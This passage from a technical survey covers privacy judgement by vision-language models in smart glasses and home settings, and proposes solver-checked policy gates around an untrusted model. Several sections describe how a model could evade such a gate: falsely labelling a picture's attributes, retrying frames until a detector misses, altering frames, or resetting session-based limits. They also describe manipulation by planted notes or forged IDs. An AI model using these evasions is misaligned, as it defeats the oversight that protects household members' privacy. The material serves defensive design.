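The 12 participants, aged 19 to 26, chose privacy settings in an interactive mock-up of four home scenarios. When they had to select everything by hand, they missed 30% of the sensitive items in the most complex scenario. When they could only accept or reject the model's suggestion, five of the 12 rejected it in one scenario because it hid something they needed, and so hid nothing. The full version, which let them edit the suggestion, scored 88.5 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65.3 for manual control.

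With the full version, participants also came closest to the number of sensitive items one of the researchers had counted. But the count is a weak measure, since someone who hides the keys instead of the letter still hides the right number of items. The study provides good evidence that people like a suggestion they can correct, but little evidence about how often the suggestion is safe.

### Failing to see and failing to judge

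Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) count models' failures directly in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* Their test, ImmersedPrivacy, has over 400 simulated scenes in homes, offices, restaurants and public places. They report 12 sets of results for eight models, four of which were tested both with and without extra reasoning.

The first tier of the test measures whether a model can find the one sensitive item in a scene, such as a medical record or a social security card, among as many as 19 harmless objects. The model receives pictures from several viewpoints and lists everything it considers sensitive. Wang and colleagues report that performance fell as they added objects. Five people who received the same pictures found the item almost every time, even among 20 objects, so the scenes aren't too hard.

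Some models often missed the sensitive item even in fairly tidy scenes. With five objects in view, Gemini 3 Flash found it 58% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Qwen3.5-27B 34%. With 15 objects, the rates were 64%, 38% and 30%, so clutter made little difference over that range. Both Gemini models ran without extra reasoning in these tests, and extra reasoning generally improved results. If a privacy engine released everything the model didn't list, each miss would be a false permit.

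A model can miss the bank letter because it doesn't recognise a letter in the picture, or because it doesn't consider the letter private. To separate these failures, Wang and colleagues ran another version of the test in which the model could request closer pictures twice, down to about 30 centimetres away, where most text is legible. Most models then found about 80% of the items however cluttered the scene was, so the fall in the first version was mainly a failure of perception. GPT-4o mini improved most, from finding almost nothing to achieving one of the best results.

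A further test put two questions to the model about the close-ups. It first had to list every object, and then say which ones were sensitive. If the item is missing from the first list, perception failed. If it is in the first list but not the second, judgement failed. With 15 objects, the results were:

| Model | Not recognised | Recognised but not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 10% | 80% |
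| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 16% | 38% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash have similar totals for different reasons. A better camera or a separate detector could help Gemini but wouldn't help Qwen much. The percentages are rough, since ten items in five layouts make only 50 scenes per model. The close-ups also inflate the models' scores, because the simulator points the camera straight at the sensitive item. In a real study, nobody would know where to point it.

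The researchers also gave four models the names of the objects as text instead of a picture. The models then found far more of the sensitive items, between 58% and 98% with five objects, but they also flagged many harmless ones. Among 15 objects, of which one was sensitive, Qwen3-Omni-Flash flagged eight on average, whereas it flagged almost nothing from pictures. Replacing pictures with reliable names therefore changed the usual mistake from a leak to a needless refusal.

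### When the company changes

The second tier keeps the task the same and changes the social setting. For example, a robot that has to clean an office may find a meeting, one person working, or an empty room. The model receives pictures and sounds, or a description of the sounds if it can't process audio, and chooses from a list of actions. The correct answer is the action that people rated most appropriate on average.

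Qwen3.5 chose the correct action 65% of the time, the highest rate of any model, and GPT-5.4 did so 64% of the time. Some mistakes were too intrusive and others too cautious. In one scenario, nine out of ten models chose to speak to a resident who was on the phone, while several stronger models chose to knock before entering an empty office. When they had to pick one action, most models picked the one they had rated highest less than half the time.

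These choices involve a robot's manners as much as information, and many errors were between two acceptable actions. The 65% therefore doesn't measure how often models make correct privacy decisions, but it does show that they often fail to adjust to who is in the room. All three of the household's rules might require that adjustment.

The third tier is closer to a camera that shares pictures. The model watches a video in which someone hides an item and explains why. For instance, she may not want the children to see her pill bottles. Later, another person who doesn't know this asks the robot to move everything on the desk to a public cabinet. The model must select every appropriate action from three options, two of which advance the task harmlessly and one of which exposes the secret.

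Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, selecting exactly the right two of the three actions in 51% of cases. Random selection would be right 14% of the time, and most models scored below 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes were mostly cautious, since 93% of the actions it selected respected the secret. Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite selected all three actions more than half the time. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered Qwen3.5's score from 30% to 18%. GPT-5.4 has no result for this tier.

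### Knowing the norm and breaking it

A model can also correctly classify sharing a piece of information as improper and share it anyway. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, tested this with 1,026 photographs, each with two stories based on contextual integrity, one where sharing the photograph is proper and one where it isn't. For example, a photographer may send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archive, but not to an employer who is screening that person for a job.

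The researchers first described the situation and asked each model whether sharing would be appropriate. Then they had the model act as an assistant with simulated email, messaging and file storage, and complete the user's task. Since there are equal numbers of proper and improper flows, the published precision and recall determine how often each model wrongly approved an improper one:

| Model | Wrongly approved when asked | Revealed image content when acting | Shared when it was proper |
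|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 56.9% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 82.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15% | 91.6% | 97.4% |

Mistral Large 3 gave the best answers of the four models but still revealed what it shouldn't have in four cases out of five. In most leaks, the assistant simply attached the file. All the models protected text better than images. GPT-5, for instance, leaked sensitive text in 20.2% of the cases where disclosure was improper.

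This is partly good news for a policy engine, because the first column has the relevant figures if the model only answers the question and other software enforces the answer. Those figures are still far too high for a camera that makes hundreds of decisions a day.

Instructions in the prompt reduced leaks, but their effects varied between models. When Wang and Zhang told Mistral to reason step by step before sharing an image, its leak rate fell from 82.1% to 8.6%, but it also shared only 13.4% of the images it should have. With the same instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's leak rate fell only from 80.0% to 69.1%. An instruction to check the flow of information against privacy norms worked better. It cut the leak rate to 29.6% for Mistral and 13.1% for Qwen, and both models still shared at least 90% of the images they should have. A household that changed its model would have to test its prompt again.

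With 1,026 cases, the sampling error on GPT-5's 56.9% is only about three percentage points either way. The cases themselves are a greater source of uncertainty, because GPT-4o helped write the stories, checked their quality and judged the leaks. People reviewed a sample of 50, and in 92% of them the majority agreed with GPT-4o on whether the flow fitted its label.

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside the models. They studied how precisely a model should answer when asked where a photograph was taken. People had labelled each of 1,198 images with one of three levels of precision: at most something vaguer than the country, the country or city, or the exact place. For example, it might be appropriate to give the exact location of a famous monument but no location for a private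 living room.

The researchers tested four small open models on 243 of these images. Without any special measures, the models revealed too much in 23.0% to 43.6% of cases and too little in 9.1% to 40.8%. A simple formula applied to the numbers that make up a model's internal state just before it answers predicted the correct level 54% to 59% of the time, whereas the models' own answers were correct only 28% to 47% of the time. The internal states therefore contained some information about the correct level that the answers didn't reflect.

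Chen and colleagues used this to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote, to make its answers less or more detailed. Excessive disclosure fell to between 16.9% and 30.7%. When they supplied the correct level from the human labels, so the model didn't have to judge it, the model still revealed too much in 7.3% to 25.7% of cases. Letting a model phrase the released answer therefore adds a second source of leaks, which doesn't arise when ordinary software blacks out a region of the picture.

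Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt mainly replaced excessive disclosure with insufficient disclosure. With Llama 3.2, excessive disclosure fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, while insufficient disclosure rose from 20.6% to 40.7%.

### Deciding what a question needs

A model can decide what information a question needs, which is a narrower judgement than deciding what is private. The masking system of Zaree and colleagues takes this approach. Detectors find faces, documents, number plates and other sensitive items. A small language model then reads the user's question, without the picture, and scores whether the answer requires each of eight kinds of sensitive information. Further steps choose which face or which lines of text to leave visible.

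To test whether the system hides an item only when a question doesn't require it, the researchers wrote pairs of questions about the same item. One might ask what a name badge says, and the other what colour the wearer's jacket is. The system passes if the badge stays readable for the first question and not for the second. Over 99 pairs, it kept the item when needed in 97.1% of cases and hid it when not needed in 71.8%. It got both right in 69.6%. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that directly chose the regions to hide got both right in 47.7%.

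Separate steps also make mistakes easier to trace. Zaree and colleagues examined 30 leaks of private text that wasn't needed to answer the question. In 28 of them, the language model had wrongly judged the text necessary, so a better detector would have prevented very few of these leaks.

The study used two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to answer questions and to attack the masked images, but not to decide what to hide. In the attacks, GPT-6.1 Sol placed 15.4% of the masked street and outdoor photographs within 25 kilometres of the true location, and Claude Opus 5.5 placed 34.2%. The leak rate therefore depends on who examines the released image, and the recipient can keep the image until a better model is available.

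The most capable models that had to judge privacy in these tests date from the first half of 2026. Their successors may do much better, especially at recognising small objects, which people do better than the models tested, so 51% or 65% should not be treated as a ceiling. The problem may still remain, because several of the failures above came from models that could already identify the right answer.

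### Whose judgement counts as correct

All these tests need a correct answer, and most base it on people's ratings, but people disagree. In the study of phone permissions by Groschupp and colleagues, either answer was reasonable in 15 of the tasks, and more than three-quarters of participants gave the same answer on only four of those.

The six language models in that study matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of tasks. But a model that always matched the majority could still wrong many individuals. If 30% of guests would mind a certain picture, a model that released it would be scored as correct, even though it exposed those guests against their wishes. The majority's opinion is therefore the wrong standard for the household's third rule.

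*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), a paper about models that rate street scenes, proposes that tests make disagreement and abstention explicit. For a privacy test, this could mean separately scoring the scenes on which nearly all raters agree, because a false permit is much harder to excuse there than in a scene that divides them.

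Groschupp and colleagues personalised two models with participants' privacy statements. Agreement rose only slightly on average, but the change for individual users ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. The losses seemed to come partly from people whose statements contradicted their decisions. Personalisation could also make a model less safe. In cases where the app plainly had no need for the data, the share of decisions in which Mistral wrongly allowed a request rose from 4.4% to 8.8%.

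A model could instead decide only when it is confident and ask the user about the rest. The researchers measured confidence by the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the word "allow" or "deny". When the system required 100% confidence to allow a request and 50% to deny one, it decided 64.3% of the requests and allowed none that the user had denied.

This limit on false permits is less useful to a household than it sounds. GPT-4o denied about 65% of all requests to begin with, so the 64.3% that the system handled must have been almost entirely denials, which can't be false permits. The user had allowed about 30% of the requests that GPT-4o denied, and still had to answer most of those it would have allowed.

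The method may not carry over to other models. GPT-4o was more confident when participants agreed more, but GPT-4.1 was not, and GPT-5 didn't provide the probabilities. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that apps wouldn't try to trick the model. A visitor who leaves a note in front of the camera to trick the model would break that assumption.

### Cases that no written rule foresaw

Despite these results, there are good reasons to use a model's judgement. Groschupp and colleagues argue that access decisions depend on too many circumstances to list. A model can use a description, screenshot or remark that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, without needing an attribute for each one.

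People are also a weak standard of comparison. Six of the phone tasks described requests that the app clearly didn't need, and participants allowed 45% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three. Across the tasks with a clear expected answer, the personalised GPT-4o disagreed with the user 518 times, and the model matched the expected answer in 86% of those cases. In SituGuard, participants working by hand overlooked nearly a third of the sensitive items.

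The household's rule about study documents has no exception for when the wearer asks to have a letter read aloud. A model could also supply that exception, because the request makes the wearer's wish clear. Zaree and colleagues' system kept 97.1% of needed items visible, which suggests that even a small model can often make this kind of exception.

Written rules help even less when someone sets a limit in passing, as the woman with the pill bottles did. Gemini 3.1 Pro both respected her wish and completed the rest of the task about half the time. A policy without an attribute for such remarks has to treat her pills like any other medicine, so a request for a picture of the desk gets the same answer whether or not she said anything.

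## Checked rules placed around a model

A household can use a vision-language model's judgement without relying on it to keep the bank letter private. The model can refuse any release, but it can't approve one unless a written policy that a solver has checked also permits it. This firmly limits what the model can do and leaves the perception step as the main source of leaks.

### What the limit requires

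Let x be a scene, together with the app that wants a picture of it. The perception step and the rest of the system turn x into a request g(x). Let M be the set of scenes that the model would release, for whatever reason, and let sem(P) be the permit set of the checked policy P. The released scenes are then

L = M ∩ {x : g(x) ∈ sem(P)}.

Every element of an intersection belongs to both sets, so every scene in L has a request in sem(P). If a solver has also proved that sem(P) ⊆ C, where C is the set of requests that the reviewed ceiling permits, then g(x) ∈ C for every released scene x. This argument doesn't depend on M, so it still holds if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it.

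The argument needs three premises:

- Every release passes through the gate. If the glasses also attach frames to crash reports, the proof doesn't cover those frames.
- P stays under the ceiling. A solver can prove this, but somebody has to repeat the proof after each edit to P.
- The attributes are true. The gate never receives the scene itself, only g(x).

The first two premises are enough to limit the requests that succeed. The household cares about scenes, though. If B is the set of scenes that it wants to keep private, the leaks are B ∩ L, and

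B ∩ L ⊆ {x ∈ B : g(x) ∈ sem(P)}.

When the attributes are true and the ceiling matches what the household intended, the set on the right is empty. But if the perception step labels the bank letter as a magazine, g(x) falls inside the permit set, and the letter leaves the house whenever the model also permits it. A ceiling that doesn't match the household's intent has the same effect, as AutoCedar's verified but wrong policies showed.

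### Ten frames a day

Some invented figures show how the two checks combine. Suppose the glasses record 5,000 frames a day, 10% of them show a document in the study, and the detector misses 2% of those. The number of document frames that the policy lets through is, on average,

5,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 10 a day.

No behaviour of the model can raise this average, because the model can only refuse some of the ten. How many it refuses depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the detector:

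| Model | Document frames released by the model alone | Released with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permits everything | 500 | 10 |
| Catches 90%, errors independent of the detector's | 50 | 1 |
| Catches 90%, but misses everything the detector misses | 50 | 10 |
| Catches 90%, including everything the detector misses | 50 | 0 |

The last three models would get the same score in an ordinary test. To tell them apart, the household would have to test the model on frames the detector missed, which are rare. Collecting 300 of them takes about 15,000 document frames, or a month of recording. Until someone has done this, the safe assumption is ten. The detector and the model are also quite likely to make the same mistakes, since a letter that is small, folded or in shadow is hard for any system to recognise.

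Ten leaks a day is an average. A detector's errors can persist from frame to frame, so the leaks may come in bursts, for example 300 in one day and none for the rest of the month.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't influence what the detector receives. Suppose the model can trigger another picture whenever the gate blocks one. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses the letter in at least one of 50 pictures is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A model that could crop or recolour a frame before the check would have more ways to get it past the detector. The gate should therefore check the original frame and limit the number of attempts.

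A miss rate of 2% is optimistic. VisGuardian's detector had a miss rate of 46% on its test images, which would raise the limit to 230 frames a day. That limit would still hold for any model, but few households would find it reassuring.

### Facts that need no camera

Some attributes don't depend on recognising anything in a picture, which makes the third premise easier to satisfy. The simplest is whether a lens cover is closed. A closed cover makes the frame black, so neither the model nor the detector can make a mistake about it, but the cover hides everything, including the keys.

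A room beacon, a small radio transmitter on the study wall, gives the household more choice. The glasses read its signal and the policy tests the result:

```
permit (principal == App::"assistant",
        action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context has room && context.room != "study" };
```

If the glasses receive no signal from any room, the attribute is missing, so the rule doesn't match and the engine refuses. Suppose the wearer is in the study for 1,000 of the 5,000 frames, including all 500 that show a document there. If the beacons work, this rule stops all 500 without a detector. It also stops the other 500 frames from the study, which might show the keys. Like a position from a map, a beacon doesn't protect a letter that is visible from the hall.

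Consent can come from a token, a short message that a guest's phone signs with a secret key. The signature shows which phone sent the message and that nobody has altered it, but not who is in the picture. A guest without a phone sends no token, so the engine needs another way to detect that guest. The household could refuse every picture from the moment the doorbell rings until all the guests have sent tokens, but somebody would have to count the guests to know when all the tokens had arrived.

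*Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things* (2018) proposes putting each fact of this kind in a separate component, an environmental situation oracle, which hides how it senses the situation. Several access-control systems can then share one oracle. With such an oracle, the household could replace a camera-based presence detector with a door sensor without rewriting its policy or repeating the proof. However, the proof's premise about the attributes might be much safer to assume with one sensor than with the other.

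Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration*, built a system for visitors' devices that needs no computer vision. The owner describes the rules in ordinary language, and a language model turns them into a structured policy, which the system validates in several stages. When a babysitter's phone joins the network, a fixed engine compares its attributes, such as its owner, with the policy and issues a signed token. A small program in front of each household device then checks the token, which adds at most 0.3 milliseconds. Shastri and colleagues report that every policy in their tests was correct. However, the attributes describe the camera and not the picture, so the babysitter either gets the live stream from the baby's room or doesn't, whatever is in view.

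### Earlier permission layers for augmented reality

Rules limiting what an app receives from a camera predate vision-language models. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, Jana, Molnar and colleagues (2013) noted that apps had to request raw video because operating systems offered nothing narrower. They proposed recognisers, system components that each detect one kind of thing, with a separate permission for each. A dancing game, for example, could receive the positions of the player's joints but no video.

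This strict limit has the unusual advantage of holding even when the recogniser makes a mistake. The game may get a wrong elbow position, but a list of joint positions cannot include a bank letter. An assistant, however, needs more than joint positions. Zhang and colleagues, who developed VisGuardian, object that such abstractions make an app less useful when it has to reason about the details of a scene, as it might when looking for keys on a crowded desk.

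*World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) takes the policy from the surroundings. An object, place or person presents a "passport" that specifies how the operating system should treat it, for instance through a visual marker on the study door. The household wouldn't have to predict every situation, and a guest could bring their own policy. But if the camera misses the marker on the door and the default is to permit, the study is unprotected. Zhang and colleagues add that markers take a lot of effort to set up at home, especially on things that move.

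Prepose, a language in which developers describe body gestures, brought a solver into this line of work in 2016. It translates each gesture into a formula, and an SMT solver checks, among other things, whether two gestures conflict. Apps are notified that a gesture has occurred without receiving the camera's data. The proofs cover only the gesture descriptions, so the sensor can still misread a movement.

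Kim, Goutam and colleagues examined 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps before they designed Erebus in 2023. Erebus limits each app to the data it needs for its function, through policies that developers write and users can change. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this approach suits AI apps, because developers can't easily say in advance which objects such an app will need. Anyone who writes a ceiling for a general assistant faces the same difficulty.

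### A gate that companies already sell

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, presents Zelkova, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that translates customers' access policies into formulas and uses an SMT solver to check whether one policy permits anything that another doesn't. A customer can write an upper or lower limit on access as an ordinary policy and compare other policies with it, or use a built-in check, such as one for publicly readable data. The solver completes 99% of these checks in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS runs the tool many millions of times a day.

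These policies mostly check account names, network addresses and file names. AWS's servers handle these values for every request, so nobody has to recognise them in a picture.

AWS has since extended the idea to software agents, in a service that became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the control has to sit outside the language model because the model is untrusted. The gateway refuses every call that no policy permits. It also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would always refuse.

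A model can write these policies from a description in English, and a solver then looks for likely mistakes: rules that permit everything, rules that can never apply, and prohibitions that cancel a permission. These checks don't require a statement of what the customer wanted. Comparing two versions of a policy is a stronger check. In one of AWS's examples, a developer adds a condition to an exception, which looks like it tightens the rule but lets more orders through. A household would make the same mistake if it changed "unless a guest is present" to "unless a guest is present and the room is the bathroom". The comparison would show that the new version is more permissive. AWS offers this comparison in an open-source tool, which a household could use to compare a policy with its ceiling.

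The premise that every release passes the gate is harder to establish. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises to check all agent traffic that goes through the gateway, so the customer must ensure that none bypasses it. AWS also offers a mode that records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for trying out a policy, but a proof about a policy in that mode does not limit what the model can release.

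The gate's position matters even more for smart glasses. AWS's gateway is between the agent and its tools. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, it already has the picture by the time it calls a tool, so the gateway can only control what happens next. To keep a picture of the bank letter from leaving the house, the household needs a gate on the glasses or on a device in the house.

### How many rules fit in the gate

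A gate can enforce only the rules that someone has written as checks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to write such checks for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They call the checks symbolic guardrails because ordinary program code, rather than a model, makes the decision.

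Of the 126 rules that were in scope for the three agents, they judged 93 (74%) to be enforceable in this way. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing the owner of a ticket with the person who wants to cancel it. The medical policy was the hardest. It is the same 88-rule policy that Mondl and colleagues later translated automatically, and the number of rules fell at each step:

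| Step | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Rules in the policy | 88 |
| Requirements that concern the agent's behaviour and are feasible with its tools | 57 |
| Enforceable by a check in code | 34 |
| Encoded for the experiment | 23 |

Of the last 11 rules to drop out, the benchmark's software already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The rules that no check could enforce concerned things like tone, invented information and common sense.

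With the 23 checks in place, no run broke any of the 23 rules. This follows from the design, because the gate rejects every call that would break one. The experiment counted only violations of those rules, so it doesn't show how often the agents broke the other rules.

Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 agent-safety benchmarks to see how many state rules that could be checked. Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow job had such rules for the agent as a whole, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. Some gave only instructions like "decline to answer" private questions, without defining "private". The household's third rule has the same problem because it doesn't define "embarrassing", and an assistant on smart glasses is among the most general-purpose agents. It would be much easier to write rules for a separate component that only finds keys.

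### Facts that the model supplies

Even a simple check can depend on input from the model. In the airline experiment, the original tool for cancelling a ticket took only the ticket number. Hong and colleagues added the user's ID so that the gate could compare it with the ticket owner's. But the model fills in that ID, so if a caller gets the model to enter the owner's ID instead of the caller's, the gate permits the cancellation. Taking the ID from the login would prevent this.

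AWS makes this distinction in one of its examples, a discount for valued customers. The customer's status comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order size. AWS points out that the policy still limits the order, because the gateway rejects any value outside the permitted range.

That works when the value is an instruction, but not when it is a description. If the model requests a refund of $400, the tool pays $400, so the policy has tested the amount the customer gets. If the model sends a picture with the field `showsDocument` set to false, the same picture goes out whether or not the field is correct. Most of the household's attributes are descriptions, so they need a source that the model can't influence. Otherwise, the model can get past the ceiling by misdescribing the picture.

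A separate detector is one such source. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies could use the results of automatic checks for harmful content, sensitive information and attempts to hijack the agent. The gateway applies each result consistently, outside the agent's code. The guarantee is limited by the detector's accuracy, as in the example with ten frames a day.

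Rules can also rely on incorrect facts about the past. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. A household could use one to require that a guest consented within the last hour, or to allow one photograph per consent. The time window can't exceed 24 hours, so a weekend guest would have to consent more than once.

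A limit that adds up only completed transfers can miss transfers that arrive together. In an example from InfoQ (2026), three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has been completed, so the limit doesn't count them. Similarly, three apps could each ask at the same time for the one photograph that a guest had agreed to, and a policy that counts only pictures already sent would permit all three. Counting requests avoids this. A simpler way around such a limit is to start a new session, because the caller chooses the session's ID and each new session starts with an empty history. For a limit on photographs to hold, the household's own gate would have to choose the ID.

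### Turning a model's judgements into rules

The systems above use rules to limit a model. In June 2026, Meta described a system that also turns a model's repeated judgements into fixed rules. It classifies stored data so that other software can enforce privacy controls. For example, a database field called "age" may hold a person's age or how long a system should keep a temporary copy of some data, and only the first is personal data.

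Fixed rules classify about 85% of the items within a few milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous. Each of these items takes seconds and about 400 times as much computing. When the model's answers follow a stable pattern, the system proposes a rule. A rule based on a single field needs at least two examples and 80% agreement, while one that combines several conditions needs at least ten and 95% agreement.

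These thresholds only select candidates. Each candidate must then pass a test on human-labelled examples, followed by a trial on live data in which its answers have no effect. A person must approve any rule that could weaken protection. In one trial, a broad rule let the system classify more items without the model but found fewer items of a sensitive kind, so Meta narrowed the rule before using it.

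Meta relies on tests here, not proofs. The fixed rules are useful because anyone can inspect them and reproduce a past decision exactly. A solver could compare them with a ceiling, if someone wrote one. That comparison would not cover the 15%, where the model's answer goes to the enforcement software in the same form as a rule's. Meta also acknowledges that a wrong classification affects every control that depends on it.

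To check quality, Meta has three language-model judges classify the same item with different instructions and takes the majority. All three judges use one model, which Meta deliberately chose to be different from the classifier's model to lower the risk that judge and classifier make the same mistakes. But the three judges may still share mistakes with each other, so their votes are weaker evidence than they look. Shared mistakes are also a reason for the household to choose a detector and a VLM that different companies trained on different pictures, and then to measure how often both fail together.

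A household could adopt part of this method. If a VLM marks pill bottles as private every time, the wearer could approve "never send pill bottles" as a rule, which would replace the model's judgement and prevent it from varying later. But the system would still have to recognise a pill bottle in every frame, whereas a database field keeps its name and source.

### What the limit costs

Requiring two approvals reduces leaks but increases needless refusals. In the worked example, the remaining 4,500 frames show no document in the study. If the detector wrongly reports a document in 4% of them and the model wrongly refuses 10%, the system refuses 10% to 14% of these harmless frames, or 450 to 630 a day, depending on how much the errors overlap.

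Suppose a more cautious setting cuts the detector's miss rate from 2% to 0.5% but raises false alarms from 4% to 20%. The limit on leaks falls from 10 frames a day to 2.5, while the detector's needless refusals rise from 180 to 900. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the letter says and how often the wearer loses the keys.

Strict rules don't always make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues measured how many tasks their agents completed with and without the checks:

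| Agent | Model | Runs that broke a rule without the checks | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The airline gains could be chance, as there were only 50 tasks, but the other two are statistically significant. The agent likely improves because the gate returns a reason for each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. Newer models would probably break fewer rules without the gate and so gain less from it.

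This also makes the automatic translation of the medical policy look better. It blocked recorded runs, in which the agent could not respond, but a live agent might have confirmed the patient's identity after the first refusal and continued. Still, Mondl and colleagues warn from their own field tests that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when rules are too narrow.

Explaining refusals is more dangerous with a camera. An explanation such as "this frame shows a document" leaks even more than a bare refusal, and it encourages the repeated attempts that weaken the limit. A gate on the glasses could show the wearer the reason for a refusal and send the assistant only a message that no picture is available.

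A more basic objection is that a ceiling loose enough to be useful excludes very little. An example from Backes and colleagues supports this. One policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everybody read every file for the course, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the first policy permits nothing that the second doesn't. But the second is nearly worthless as a ceiling, because it lets any stranger read the class list.

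The objection is weaker when the harm is concentrated in a few requests. In the toy household, the rule "no documents from the study" excludes only 24 of the 720 possible requests (3.3%), but under it a hostile model can release at most 10 document frames a day instead of 500. A ceiling's value is therefore better measured by the number of harmful releases it would prevent if the model permitted everything than by the share of requests it excludes.

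By that measure, the objection holds for the third rule. If no attribute separates embarrassing pictures of consenting guests from harmless ones, a ceiling must either permit both kinds or refuse both.

The household can still set different ceilings for different recipients. A shopping app needs no pictures of guests, so it loses nothing under a strict ceiling. The wearer's sister may receive any picture of a consenting guest, so only the model can withhold embarrassing ones from her.
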